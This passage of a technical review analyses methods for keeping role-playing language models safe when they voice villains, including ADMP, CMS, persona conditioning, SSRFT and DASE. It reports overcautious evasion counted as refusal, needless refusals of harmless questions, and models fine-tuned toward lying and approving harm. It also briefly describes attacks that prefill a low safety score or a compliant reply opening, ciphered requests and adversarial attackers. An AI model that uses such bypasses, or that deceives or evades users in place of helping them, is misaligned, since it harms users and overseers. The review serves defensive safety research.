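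They scored about 522,000 RoleBench samples from all 95 characters and wrote the two scores in front of each reply. (That is about three times RoleBench's published size, so they probably included several candidate replies to each question.) The training text for Gaston's answer about sorting numbers might give 4.1 for role-play and −1.3 for safety, followed by the boast. With $c$ for the character's description, $R_p$ for the role-play score and $R_s$ for the safety score, the loss for one sample is

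$$-\log p(R_p,R_s\mid c,u)\;-\;\log p(a\mid c,u,R_p,R_s).$$

The first term trains the model to generate the scores, and the second trains it to write a reply that fits them. In Rewards-in-Context, a developer or user sets the scores in the prompt, whereas an ADMP model generates them based on the character and the question.

### Targets or forecasts

Nothing in this first stage rewards a high safety score. The model learns to state the scores that such replies usually get, and for a villain's replies these may be low. If it learned the training data perfectly, it would write the same replies as a model with plain fine-tuning. Summing over all possible pairs of scores $R$ gives

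$$\sum_R p(R\mid c,u)\,p(a\mid c,u,R)=p(a\mid c,u),$$

and the right-hand side is what plain fine-tuning learns. Stating scores should therefore not change how often the villain says something harmful.

The first stage nevertheless improved the safety scores of both models. Perhaps learning to predict the scorer's rating teaches a model which remarks people find offensive, and the multiple-choice questions test this judgment. If so, the model has become better at recognizing offensive language but not necessarily less likely to use it.

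The dialogues printed in the paper, which come from a LLaMA model that had gone through both stages, also suggest that the scores are forecasts rather than targets. A safety target should rise with the danger of the question, but when the model played Hannibal Lecter, the safety score in its replies fell from 30.6 for the question about his favourite dish to 11.6 for the one about killing a computer scientist. When it played Anton Chigurh, the hitman in *No Country for Old Men*, it generated negative safety scores for all four replies to a user who was insulting him.

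Tang and colleagues generated 20 replies to each of 500 samples and compared the stated scores with the reward models' scores for the replies. They found a clear positive correlation, especially for safety. The model could also produce this correlation by predicting its scores accurately, because an innocent question tends to get both a high stated score and a harmless reply. To show that the stated score steers the reply, researchers would have to vary the score while keeping the question fixed. Yang and colleagues tested their own method by requesting particular scores, and the replies' measured scores rose with the requested ones.

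If ADMP models respond in the same way, developers could fill in a high safety score instead of letting the model generate one. However, an attacker who can write the opening words of the model's reply could fill in a very low score.

### Coupling Margin Sampling

The second stage, Coupling Margin Sampling (CMS), trains the model further on conversations where a villain seems most likely to say something harmful. Tang and colleagues argue that such conversations are rare in RoleBench. They selected 4,886 samples closely tied to the stories of the same 21 villains they used in the villain-share experiment.

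To measure the risk in each sample, they had GPT-4 write a library of provocative lines. One prompt asked it to choose someone the villain had wronged or who opposed him, and write a line confronting him. Another asked for questions that would draw out prejudice, for instance by appealing to old grievances or a wish for revenge. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, then compared the sample's question with each library line $q_i$. The risk coupling score is the average similarity over the $n$ lines, rescaled afterwards:

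$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(E(c+u),\,E(c+q_i)\big).$$

Here $E$ is the embedding and $c+u$ is the character's description joined to the question. The method turns $G$ into a random safety weight $w_s$ and a role-play weight $w_p$:

$$\mu=w_{\min}+\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{1+e^{-k(G-0.5)}},\qquad w_s\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\,1-G),\qquad w_p=1-w_s.$$

The second number in the normal distribution is its standard deviation, so a riskier question gets a safety weight that is higher on average and varies less. The weights then determine the scores that the model must aim for. The safety target is always the highest possible score, and the role-play target is

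$$2w_p\,(R_p^{\max}-R_p^{\min})+R_p^{\min}.$$

The table shows two worked cases that use the illustrative values $w_{\min}=0.5$, $w_{\max}=1$, $k=5$, and role-play scores from −5 to 5. The role-play weight and target are calculated from the average safety weight.

| | $G=0.2$ | $G=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average safety weight | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Standard deviation | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Role-play weight | 0.41 | 0.09 |
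| Safety target | maximum | maximum |
| Role-play target | 3.2 | −3.2 |

With these targets in place, the model then writes 20 replies to each of the 4,886 questions, for a total of nearly 98,000. Tang and colleagues keep the replies whose actual safety score is above a threshold, add them to the original data and train the model again.

In this scheme, the safety target is already at its maximum, so a risky question only lowers the role-play target. Training therefore teaches the model to play the villain badly in the conversations that are most about him. The method assumes this trade-off. The underlying optimization would allow the maximum for both scores, but Yang and colleagues linked the targets to the weights by hand so that users could adjust the balance. Their rule also sets an objective's target to the maximum only if its weight is at least one half. In the example with $G=0.2$,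 about 45% of the random safety weights fall below one half, and another 30% exceed 1, which makes the role-play weight negative. Tang and colleagues don't mention cutting off such values.

Averaging over the library is another weakness. Suppose a question matches one of 100 provocative lines exactly and has a similarity of 0.5 with the other 99. Its average is 0.505, lower than that of a vague question with a similarity of 0.55 to every line. Using the closest match would avoid this. The library also consists of accusations and provocations, while many dangerous requests are friendly. For example, the user who gets the Joker's bomb instructions only asks calmly whether his plan needs so many resources, which might get a low $G$.

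The safety scorer learned only to compare replies to the same question, so a fixed threshold could accept all 20 replies to one question and none to another. The filter also ignores how well a reply plays the character, so a reply that drops the character can still pass. Keeping the best portrayal among the safest few replies to each question would address both problems.

### How much the adaptation matters

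Tang and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 1 to 10 and describe its influence as strong. With the illustrative constants, $k=1$ gives average safety weights of 0.71 and 0.79 for the two values of $G$, so the weight barely adapts, while $k=10$ gives 0.52 and 0.98. But the labels on the safety axis of their chart run only from 0.646 to 0.650, so adapting the average weight to the risk seems to have made very little difference.

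They also report that removing the risk coupling score lowered safety, but give no numbers in the text. The threshold had a larger effect than $k$. Raising the threshold from −5 to 5 increased safety by up to about 0.03 and slightly reduced role-play performance.

In another test, Tang and colleagues left out the stated scores and trained on the original data plus the replies selected by CMS. The model did worse than with the full method but better than with plain fine-tuning, so some of the benefit comes just from adding replies that the safety scorer rates highly. Repeating CMS brought smaller gains after the first round, and safety eventually fell. They suspect that the sampled replies were getting worse. That would be natural when replies are repeatedly selected with a scorer that is wrong about a quarter of the time.

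### Results on two models

Tang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-Nemo-Base-2407-12B with LoRA. The role-play score is the average of five SocialBench measures, and the safety score is the average of SafetyBench's offensiveness and bias scores. Higher is better for both.

| Method | LLaMA role-play | LLaMA safety | Mistral role-play | Mistral safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.593 | 0.550 | 0.673 | 0.645 |
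| DPO | 0.614 | 0.475 | 0.684 | 0.597 |
| ORPO | 0.632 | 0.482 | 0.675 | 0.654 |
| SimPO | 0.617 | 0.390 | 0.599 | 0.598 |
| MODPO | 0.578 | 0.457 | 0.626 | 0.565 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.586 | 0.476 | 0.644 | 0.603 |
| ADMP, first stage only | 0.618 | 0.589 | 0.711 | 0.680 |
| ADMP with CMS | 0.633 | 0.649 | 0.644 | 0.722 |

(The paper prints 0.594 for LLaMA's safety after the first stage, but the two scores in that row average 0.589.)

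On LLaMA, the full method had the highest safety and role-play scores, though ORPO's role-play score was practically the same. On Mistral, CMS raised safety by 0.042 but lowered role-play by 0.067, to below plain fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues call the loss in role-play from CMS minimal, which is true only for LLaMA. For Mistral, the first stage alone beat plain fine-tuning on both measures and may be the better choice.

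The averages hide what happened to the villains. The next table shows the scores behind them.

| Measure | LLaMA, first stage | LLaMA, with CMS | Mistral, first stage | Mistral, with CMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role knowledge | 0.757 | 0.808 | 0.863 | 0.804 |
| Role style | 0.644 | 0.598 | 0.725 | 0.690 |
| Neutral social preference | 0.628 | 0.654 | 0.688 | 0.562 |
| Positive social preference | 0.667 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.662 |
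| Negative social preference | 0.396 | 0.376 | 0.551 | 0.503 |
| Offensiveness | 0.564 | 0.554 | 0.597 | 0.677 |
| Bias | 0.613 | 0.744 | 0.764 | 0.767 |

Both models scored lower with CMS added on style and negative social preference, the two measures closest to acting a villain. LLaMA's average still rose because it improved on other measures, including the questions where a character is supposed to cooperate. Its negative social preference score fell only slightly, by the equivalent of about 12 of the 606 questions that Chen and colleagues wrote for that measure. But this is the pattern one would expect from a method that makes villains milder.

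The safety gains are also inconsistent. CMS improved LLaMA's bias score but slightly lowered its offensiveness score, while nearly all of Mistral's gain was in offensiveness. If CMS taught general caution, one would expect both scores to rise in both models. Tang and colleagues report no repeat runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Preference training on role-play rankings

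ORPO and SimPO train a model on pairs of replies, as DPO does, but don't use the original model as a reference. Tang and colleagues took the pairs from RoleBench, which ranks replies on role-play. On LLaMA, all three methods improved role-play but lowered safety, with SimPO lowering it most, from 0.550 to 0.390. The SimPO model's bias score was 0.321, far below the 0.50 expected from guessing, so it must have picked wrong answers systematically. On Mistral, DPO and SimPO again lowered safety, but ORPO raised it slightly.

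These losses don't show that preference training is dangerous in itself. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety training survived later DPO for helpfulness, though safety and helpfulness were negatively correlated across the training configurations. That study tested agents on a single benchmark. In the experiment by Jun and colleagues on villain portrayals, general preference training made portrayals of immoral characters less faithful, the reverse of the LLaMA result. DPO moves a model toward whatever the pairs reward, so if the preferred reply is always the more convincing villain, nothing in the pairs rewards staying polite.

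MODPO and Rewards-in-Context use both reward models but did worse than plain fine-tuning on role-play and safety, with LLaMA and with Mistral. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning competing goals. The result is surprising for Rewards-in-Context because it is so similar to ADMP. One possible reason is that Tang and colleagues normalized and combined the two scores for these baselines. Yang and colleagues intended the model to learn to respond to safety and role-play separately, which it couldn't do if the scores were combined into a single number. The result also depends on the target scores the model received during the test, which Tang and colleagues don't report.

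### A Joker who won't hurt children

The safety scorer's input doesn't include the character, so the same reply gets the same score whether it comes from the Joker or from Shrek. This is right for bomb instructions, which are equally dangerous from anyone, but it is a problem for threats and boasts. The example on the scorer's model card is an insult to someone just out of prison. A scorer trained to give such remarks low scores will probably do the same to a villain's menacing lines, even when they don't help the user cause harm.

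The paper's main case study shows the effect. Tang and colleagues asked three versions of the Joker whether he drew the line anywhere. The version with plain fine-tuning answered, "Lines? What are those?" The DPO version also rejected the idea. The ADMP version stated a role-play score of −2.2 and a safety score of 3.0. Its answer began by declaring that life has no rules, then added, "I won't hurt children, for example. I won't target the innocent."

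They consider this reply safer and still in character, but the second claim is hard to accept. The prompt describes the Joker as chaotic, anarchistic and unpredictable, and in *The Dark Knight* he puts explosives on two ferries full of passengers. An unpredictable man might have an unexpected scruple, but sparing the innocent is a consistent moral rule. It also contradicts the first half of his own answer, though the reply does insist that he is still dangerous. A shorter dialogue in the same paper includes a similar scruple, so the model may tend to add them.

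The change also does little for safety. The user asked about the Joker's principles and requested nothing harmful, and none of the three replies would help anyone commit a crime. ADMP has turned a villain into a morally ambiguous character, roughly the step from Level 4 to Level 3 on the scale used by Yi and colleagues. A game developer might want such a character, but the writer should decide that. A more useful safety method would let the Joker deny having any limits but stop the model from explaining how to build a bomb.

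Lecter's answer about the computer scientist shows the opposite problem. The ADMP version said he would need to dispose of any evidence, then proposed a lobster bisque in honour of the victim's intellect. Tang and colleagues praise this reply and criticize the plain version's, although both go along with the murder and differ mainly in the dish Lecter serves.

They judge Chigurh's replies just as unevenly. They find a dangerous implication in the DPO version's statement that people who harm the innocent must face justice. But in the ADMP version, Chigurh calls himself "someone who enforces justice" and later warns the user that he doesn't know what Chigurh is capable of.

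### What the human raters compared

Tang and colleagues also had three graduate students trained in human-computer interaction talk to models playing five villains: the Joker, Lecter, Chigurh, Voldemort and Norman Bates. The students used five models (the full ADMP method, plain fine-tuning, DPO, ORPO and Rewards-in-Context) and produced 250 dialogues of up to four turns, 50 with each model. They then compared pairs of dialogues from one another's sessions without being told which model had written them. They judged role-play by knowledge and style, and safety by potentially harmful content.

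ADMP did about as well as the other models on role-play and best on safety. Only Lecter is among the 21 villains used in CMS, so the result is some evidence that the effect extends to characters outside that set. It is also better evidence than the multiple-choice tests, because people judged what the models wrote.

The paper shows the results only as bars, without numbers, and each model had just ten dialogues per villain. Agreement between the raters was substantial (Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 for safety and 0.65 for role-play, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it was measured on a separate, small set of public dialogues. The ADMP replies printed in the paper include the scores they state. The paper doesn't mention removing these scores, and if the students saw them, they could easily tell which dialogues were ADMP's.

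Judging role-play by knowledge and style also misses the change in the Joker's values, because he can keep his laugh and his talk of chaos while acquiring a conscience. The raters should have judged separately whether each villain's choices and values fitted the character. *RoleCDE* would test this more directly, with dilemmas in which a character's values conflict with a model's alignment training.

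### Safety scores without refusals

The multiple-choice gains may bring only small improvements in the safety of what a model writes. Zhang and colleagues turned 70 difficult SafetyBench questions into ordinary user queries and tried both forms on six chat models. The correlation between multiple-choice accuracy and safe answers to the open-ended queries was 0.91. The least accurate model got 22.9% of the multiple-choice questions right and gave safe answers to 75.7% of the open-ended queries, while GPT-4 scored 78.6% and 91.4%. A 56-point difference in multiple-choice accuracy therefore corresponded to a 16-point difference in safe answers. At that rate, LLaMA's gain of about 10 points from ADMP with CMS would mean roughly 3 points more safe answers. This is a very rough estimate from a few models on hard questions in Chinese, and it doesn't cover requests for criminal help.

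Another limitation is that the Mistral model is a base version, without assistant training, and LLaMA-3-8B may be one too. The models may therefore have refused few harmful requests even before fine-tuning, so the ADMP results can't be compared with those of Zhao and colleagues, who started from chat models.

To compare ADMP and SaRFT directly, researchers could use each method to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same villains, then send both models the standard harmful requests and requests for real criminal help that fit each villain's story. They should count usable harmful help separately from menace, because ADMP's safety scorer may reduce the menace without reducing the help.

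## Training toward a cautious or disagreeable persona

Personas can also strengthen refusals. In 2026, one team trained models to stay warm with disagreeable users, another trained a kind and principled character into a model's weights, and a third had characters refuse harmful requests for their own reasons. Only the third team included villains, and none of the three teams trained a model on a villain's dialogue.

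### Warm answers to disagreeable users

Agreeableness is one of the "Big Five" personality traits in psychology. People who score low on it tend to be sceptical, blunt and hard to pressure. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, used the trait to protect models that developers train to be warm and empathetic. They gave the disagreeable persona to the user rather than the model. In the training conversations, the user challenges the model sceptically, and the model answers warmly and calmly.

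Low agreeableness was chosen through a pilot experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned separately on each of ten parts of a personality dataset, one for the high end and one for the low end of each Big Five trait. The model trained on the low-agreeableness part answered the fewest harmful requests.

The main experiment used about 3,000 exchanges from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, which GPT-4o rewrote. The generic warmth version changes only the replies, the user-only version changes only the user's messages, and the full method changes both. The full method's instructions tell GPT-4o to acknowledge tension without mirroring hostility, but they also include a safety instruction to refuse harmful requests when needed.

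The researchers trained four models with LoRA and sent each one 300 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained none of about 30 refusal phrases, so lower is safer.

| Training data | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.0 | 95.7 | 40.3 | 60.7 |
| Generic warmth | 51.7 | 56.3 | 49.0 | 36.0 |
| User-only | 18.0 | 22.3 | 35.7 | 32.3 |
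| Full method | 42.3 | 27.7 | 41.3 | 26.7 |

The full method did better than generic warmth training on every model, but it left SmolLM3 and Qwen slightly less safe than they were before training. After correction for multiple comparisons, its advantage over generic warmth on this test was statistically significant only for Llama. This version of Llama rarely refused before training, and even generic warmth training made it much safer, so its results are better evidence of how a model acquires refusals than of how it keeps them.

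Cheung and Yang write that the full method improved both safety measures on all four models, but their figures don't support this in comparison with either the original models or generic warmth. Two models did worse than the originals on the 300 requests. On a second set of 265 requests, Qwen gave harmful answers more often with the full method (37.7%) than with generic warmth (32.1%).

The user-only version, which kept the original replies, was the safest on three of the four models. This is the paper's best evidence that disagreeable users in the training data help. But user-only training made two of the models less warm, so the researchers also rewrote the replies.

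A search for refusal phrases can also count evasion as safety. In one example, a user asks for torture methods and the trained model replies that it isn't sure what the user means and would be happy to help if told more. The researchers call this a warm refusal. They did not test for needless refusals, so some of the gain may come from models becoming vaguer about everything. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points.

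The premise that warmth weakens refusals is in doubt. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five chat models on warmer replies. The models made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, but they refused the harmful requests in AdvBench about as often as before.

### Warmth and compliance inside the model

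Cheung and Yang suggest that generic warmth training is risky because warmth and compliance lie close together in a model's activations, so pushing a model toward one also pushes it toward the other. To find the warmth direction, they subtracted the average activation for neutral conversations from the average for emotionally supportive ones. For the compliance direction, they compared 100 harmful requests that the original Llama had answered with 54 that it had refused. They then measured the angle $\theta$ between the two directions:

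$$\cos\theta=\frac{v_{\text{warm}}\cdot v_{\text{comply}}}{\lVert v_{\text{warm}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{comply}}\rVert}.$$

The average absolute cosine similarity was 0.846 in the original Llama, not far from the value of 1 for identical directions, but only 0.03 to 0.07 in the other three models. The close link therefore appeared only in the original Llama, the one model of the four with almost no safety training.

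The effect of training fits the theory even less well. Generic warmth training should have kept the directions close together, but it reduced Llama's value to 0.029, almost the same as the full method's 0.026. Both values are close to chance, since the average absolute cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, or 0.012 for Llama's 4,096 dimensions. The two Llama models gave harmful answers at very different rates (56.3% and 27.7%), so this angle can't explain the difference. Cheung and Yang describe the evidence as exploratory.

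### Disagreeable and malicious speakers

Many villains are both disagreeable and malicious, but the two traits should affect refusals in opposite ways. A disagreeable person resists pressure, including pressure to do something wrong, while a malicious person doesn't mind causing harm, or enjoys it.

Let $c$ be the chance that a speaker goes along with a harmless request, and $m$ the chance that harm to others doesn't put him off. If the two are independent, he gives harmful help with probability

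$$H=c\,m.$$

The table uses invented values.

| Speaker | $c$ | $m$ | Harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 0.95 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Disagreeable but decent | 0.50 | 0.03 | 1.5% |
| Malicious and obliging | 0.95 | 0.80 | 76% |
| Malicious and disagreeable | 0.30 | 0.80 | 24% |

An unpleasant character can therefore be safer than a pleasant one. But the disagreeable speaker is safer because he refuses more requests in general, including harmless ones, so measuring only his refusals of harmful requests would make him look better than he is. Rudeness is also different from disagreeableness. Gaston, for example, is rude but will gladly answer any question that lets him show off.

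Some experiments support the idea that agreeable speakers give in more easily. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) gave 13 small models 275 personas and asked them to endorse users' opinions. In nine of the models, the more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often. *The Better Angels of Machine Personality* (2024) found that models fine-tuned to the Myers-Briggs "feeling" types, which psychologists associate with agreeableness, were easier to jailbreak than models fine-tuned to other types.

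Other experiments found the opposite, perhaps because models confuse agreeableness with goodness and disagreeableness with malice. *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) describes a simulation of the Milgram experiment, in which an authority figure tells participants to give someone increasingly strong electric shocks. In a study of real people, the more agreeable participants were willing to give stronger shocks. By contrast, models prompted to be disagreeable rarely withdrew, while agreeable ones withdrew early.

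Xu, Sanghi and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Bullying the Machine*, likewise found that models with less agreeable personas gave more unsafe answers when another model bullied them. NUS Computing's summary of the paper gives "is critical and not easily influenced" as an example of the wording for low agreeableness, though a person who fits that description ought to be hard to bully. Prompting for low agreeableness also increased toxic and biased output in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (2025).

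The evidence on malicious personas is more consistent. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on the answers that a manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic person would give to personality questionnaires. Training on only 36 answers typical of a manipulative person raised the models' average approval of harmful acts that served no greater good from 22.3% to 54.0%. The models also lied more often for gain. Lulla and colleagues did not measure refusals, but their results agree in direction with those from the evil-trained models of Su and colleagues.

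According to Lulla and colleagues, people with these dark traits tend to be low in both agreeableness and honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity and fairness. This association may be why a model treats "disagreeable" as "evil". A developer who wants a gruff but decent character should therefore state the character's scruples explicitly, since the model might otherwise portray him without any.

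None of these studies trained a model to speak as a disagreeable but decent character and then counted its refusals. Cheung and Yang trained models to speak warmly, and most of the other studies used prompts. A future study could run this test by training a model on RoleBench's Gregory House, who is disagreeable but saves lives.

### A safe role in the weights

*Beyond Refusal Patterns* introduces Supervised Safe-Role Fine-Tuning (SSRFT), which trains a model to play a good character by default. Ordinary refusal training can teach a model to open with "I cannot" without teaching it much about why it should refuse. SSRFT instead uses many harmless questions that reveal the character's values, plus a few refusals.

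The researchers first had Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, invent a fictional person who is honest, kind, polite and competent at almost any task, and who "never offends others". The training data then came from four steps:

1. They collected 609 items from two personality tests and the World Values Survey, and Qwen3-Max answered them as the character.
2. Qwen3-Max rewrote the items as everyday situations and answered those too. For example, "I make friends easily" became a question about accepting an invitation from a new neighbour.
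3. It answered 240 harmful requests with refusals based on the character's principles, such as respect for human dignity.
4. It graded the results and regenerated weak ones, and people reviewed those that kept failing.

This should give about 1,460 examples, which is consistent with the reported batch size and number of updates. The researchers then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning and left the character's description out of the training data, so the model had to learn the role from the replies alone.

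For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on standard refusals to the same 240 requests, mixed with ordinary conversations of about the same total length. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over five tests. The forced-opening columns average three tests in which they wrote a compliant opening for the model's reply and let the model continue. The last two columns show how often the models fully answered harmless questions that sound dangerous.

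| Model | Unsafe, original | Unsafe, standard refusals | Unsafe, SSRFT | Forced opening, standard refusals | Forced opening, SSRFT | Harmless answered, standard refusals | Harmless answered, SSRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.6 | 14.1 | 14.4 | 41.3 | 19.6 | 24.0 | 35.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | 73.6 | 7.7 | 1.8 | 65.1 | 23.3 | 24.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8 | 15.3 | 8.7 | 42.6 | 16.5 | 30.0 | 54.0 |
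| LRC-4B | 37.2 | 22.2 | 18.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 | 49.6 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 24.1 | 20.6 | 21.9 | 17.2 | 28.6 | 26.4 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.5 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 56.8 | 66.4 |

The forced-opening results matter most for role-play, because a villain's voice changes how a reply begins. In those tests, the first four models, which had no assistant training of their own, gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers after SSRFT as after training on standard refusals. A model whose caution doesn't depend on its first few words might stay more cautious when it learns to open its replies in a villain's voice.

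The results are less encouraging for the two chat models, the kind of model that developers usually turn into characters. On the five regular tests, both were less safe with SSRFT than with standard refusals. With a forced opening, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct also did worse than before any extra training (28.6%, up from 22.5%). The researchers suggest that a chat model already has a persona, which makes it harder to train in another.

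SSRFT models refused harmless questions less often than models trained on standard refusals, but probably more often than the original models. The researchers say the originals already answered most harmless questions but give no figures for them, so the size of any increase is unknown. After SSRFT, even the best model fully answered only two thirds of these questions and fully refused 27.2%. Scores on nine tests of general ability hardly changed, with averages between 0.2 points lower and 1.3 points higher than the originals'.

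The character may not be responsible for the gains. Refusals made up about a sixth of the SSRFT examples but nearly half of those in the comparison set, where the ordinary conversations were fewer and longer. When the researchers removed the everyday situations, Gemma's unsafe answers fell to 0.7%, but it answered only 9.6% of the harmless questions. The balance between short harmless questions and refusals clearly matters. A better control would use the same questions, answered by a plain assistant instead of the character.

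### Refusal in character

The safe role refuses on moral grounds, which would sound wrong coming from a villain, and a stock refusal like "I can't help with that" would break the illusion. But a villain can still refuse for reasons that fit his character. A vain man may want to keep his methods secret, a careful criminal may not trust a stranger, and a snob may find the request vulgar.

Liao, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Stay in Character, Stay Safe*, built a system that produces such refusals without changing the model's weights. In Dual-Cycle Adversarial Self-Evolution (DASE), one model writes requests designed to exploit a character's traits, and another plays the character. A judge checks each reply for safety and for faithfulness to the character. The aim is to maximize the product of the two scores,

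$$J=S\cdot C,$$

so a reply that scores zero on either is worthless. When a reply fails, the system rewrites it until it passes and stores it as an example. It also turns the failure into a written rule, either for all characters or for this one. When an attack fails, the attacking model changes its strategy. For each new request, the system adds the most relevant rules and examples to the character's prompt.

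In the printed example, a user asks the characters for an undetectable poison. The heroic D'Artagnan calls poison "the weapon of a coward and a snake" and says a musketeer settles disputes with steel. Freddy Krueger finds the idea pathetic and refuses to give a chemistry lesson. A general rule already required both characters to refuse, and each character's own rules and examples determined how they did it.

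This separation matters because a villain's reasons make poor safety rules. If Freddy refused only because poison is boring, a user could get around the refusal by asking for something more exciting. Contempt for poison would also make no sense for a character who is a poisoner.

Another problem with Freddy's reply is that it encourages violence. The user has just said he wants an enemy to suffer, and Freddy tells him, "Use your claws!" Liao and colleagues count the reply as safe and in character, and a refusal test would presumably pass it because it contains no recipe. Gaston's laugh about bleach was nearly the reverse, a harmless reply that counted as a failure to refuse. A better rule would let Freddy insult the user without suggesting another way to hurt someone.

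Liao and colleagues tested DASE on ten RoleBench characters with two large models. The table shows the averages alongside the published results for SaRFT, which are for the much smaller Llama-3-8B. The last column covers requests hidden in a cipher or in computer code.

| Model | Role-play | Refusals | Refusals of hidden requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.36 | 97.16% | 79.55% |
| GPT-5.2 with DASE | 35.60 | 97.84% | 84.00% |
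| Kimi-K2 | 24.61 | 96.13% | 62.50% |
| Kimi-K2 with DASE | 35.42 | 97.40% | 78.33% |
| Llama-3-8B with SaRFT | 26.91 | 84.36% | 59.55% |

They present this as an improvement over SaRFT, but GPT-5.2 without DASE already refused more often than any SaRFT model. The models differ too much for the comparison to show which method is better. Running DASE on Llama-3-8B would be a fairer comparison.

The role-play gain of 11 to 12 points depends mostly on the stored examples. Without them, Kimi-K2 scored 26.51. The examples may mainly teach the model the brevity and wording that raise Rouge-L scores, rather than a better grasp of the character. Liao and colleagues don't say whether the RoleBench questions they used to build the examples were separate from the test questions.

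Attacks written for a particular character are the most relevant test for villains. Against the strongest attacker, the refusal rate was 62% without DASE and 76% after 1,000 rounds, so about a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. The characters include Freddy and Deadpool, but there are no separate scores for them, so DASE could have helped heroes more than villains without the averages showing it.

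### Combining these methods with villain dialogue

DASE would be the easiest of the three to combine with role-play fine-tuning, because it only adds text to the prompt. A developer could train a small model on Freddy's dialogue and then supply the rules and examples. The rules transfer to some extent, since Kimi-K2 refused 70.15% of hidden requests when given rules and examples developed on GPT-5.2. But a small model that has lost most of its refusals might not follow written rules as well as Kimi-K2 does.

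Training the safe role first and the villain second looks less promising. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a model trained to have a good character was slower to learn harmful answers when later training rewarded them, but by the end it gave them about as often as a model without that character. *Disentangling Intent from Role* instead proposes training a model to refuse consistently, whatever persona the prompt gives it. It is unclear whether that consistency would survive fine-tuning on a villain.

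Applying the SSRFT recipe directly to a villain could be dangerous, because Freddy's honest answers to hundreds of questions about his values would closely resemble the data that Lulla and colleagues used to make models approve of harm. The recipe's refusals would be safer to reuse than its questions about values.

Cheung and Yang's user-only data would also be easy to adapt, since a developer could make the questions in RoleBench more sceptical and leave the villain's replies unchanged. The full method's warm replies would be out of character for most villains. However, hostile questions might provoke the character, and Tang and colleagues consider provocation one of the triggers for harmful replies.

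The most natural combination may be to add in-character refusals to the villain's training data. RoleBench's filter leaves almost no refusals in Gaston's data. Adding standard refusals in the assistant's voice might teach the model that the assistant refuses but Gaston doesn't, whereas refusals in Gaston's own voice would show that he refuses too. An earlier role-play project, cited in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, used training data in which Beethoven refuses to write a Python program. Those refusals kept the character within his knowledge, but the same kind of example could keep a villain from giving dangerous help.

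Researchers could test this by training three copies of a chat model on Gaston's RoleBench data. The first copy would get no additional data, the second would also get 240 standard refusals, and the third would instead get 240 refusals of the same requests in Gaston's voice. Researchers should count usable harmful help and encouragement of violence separately, and include harmless questions about crimes in fiction to detect needless refusals.
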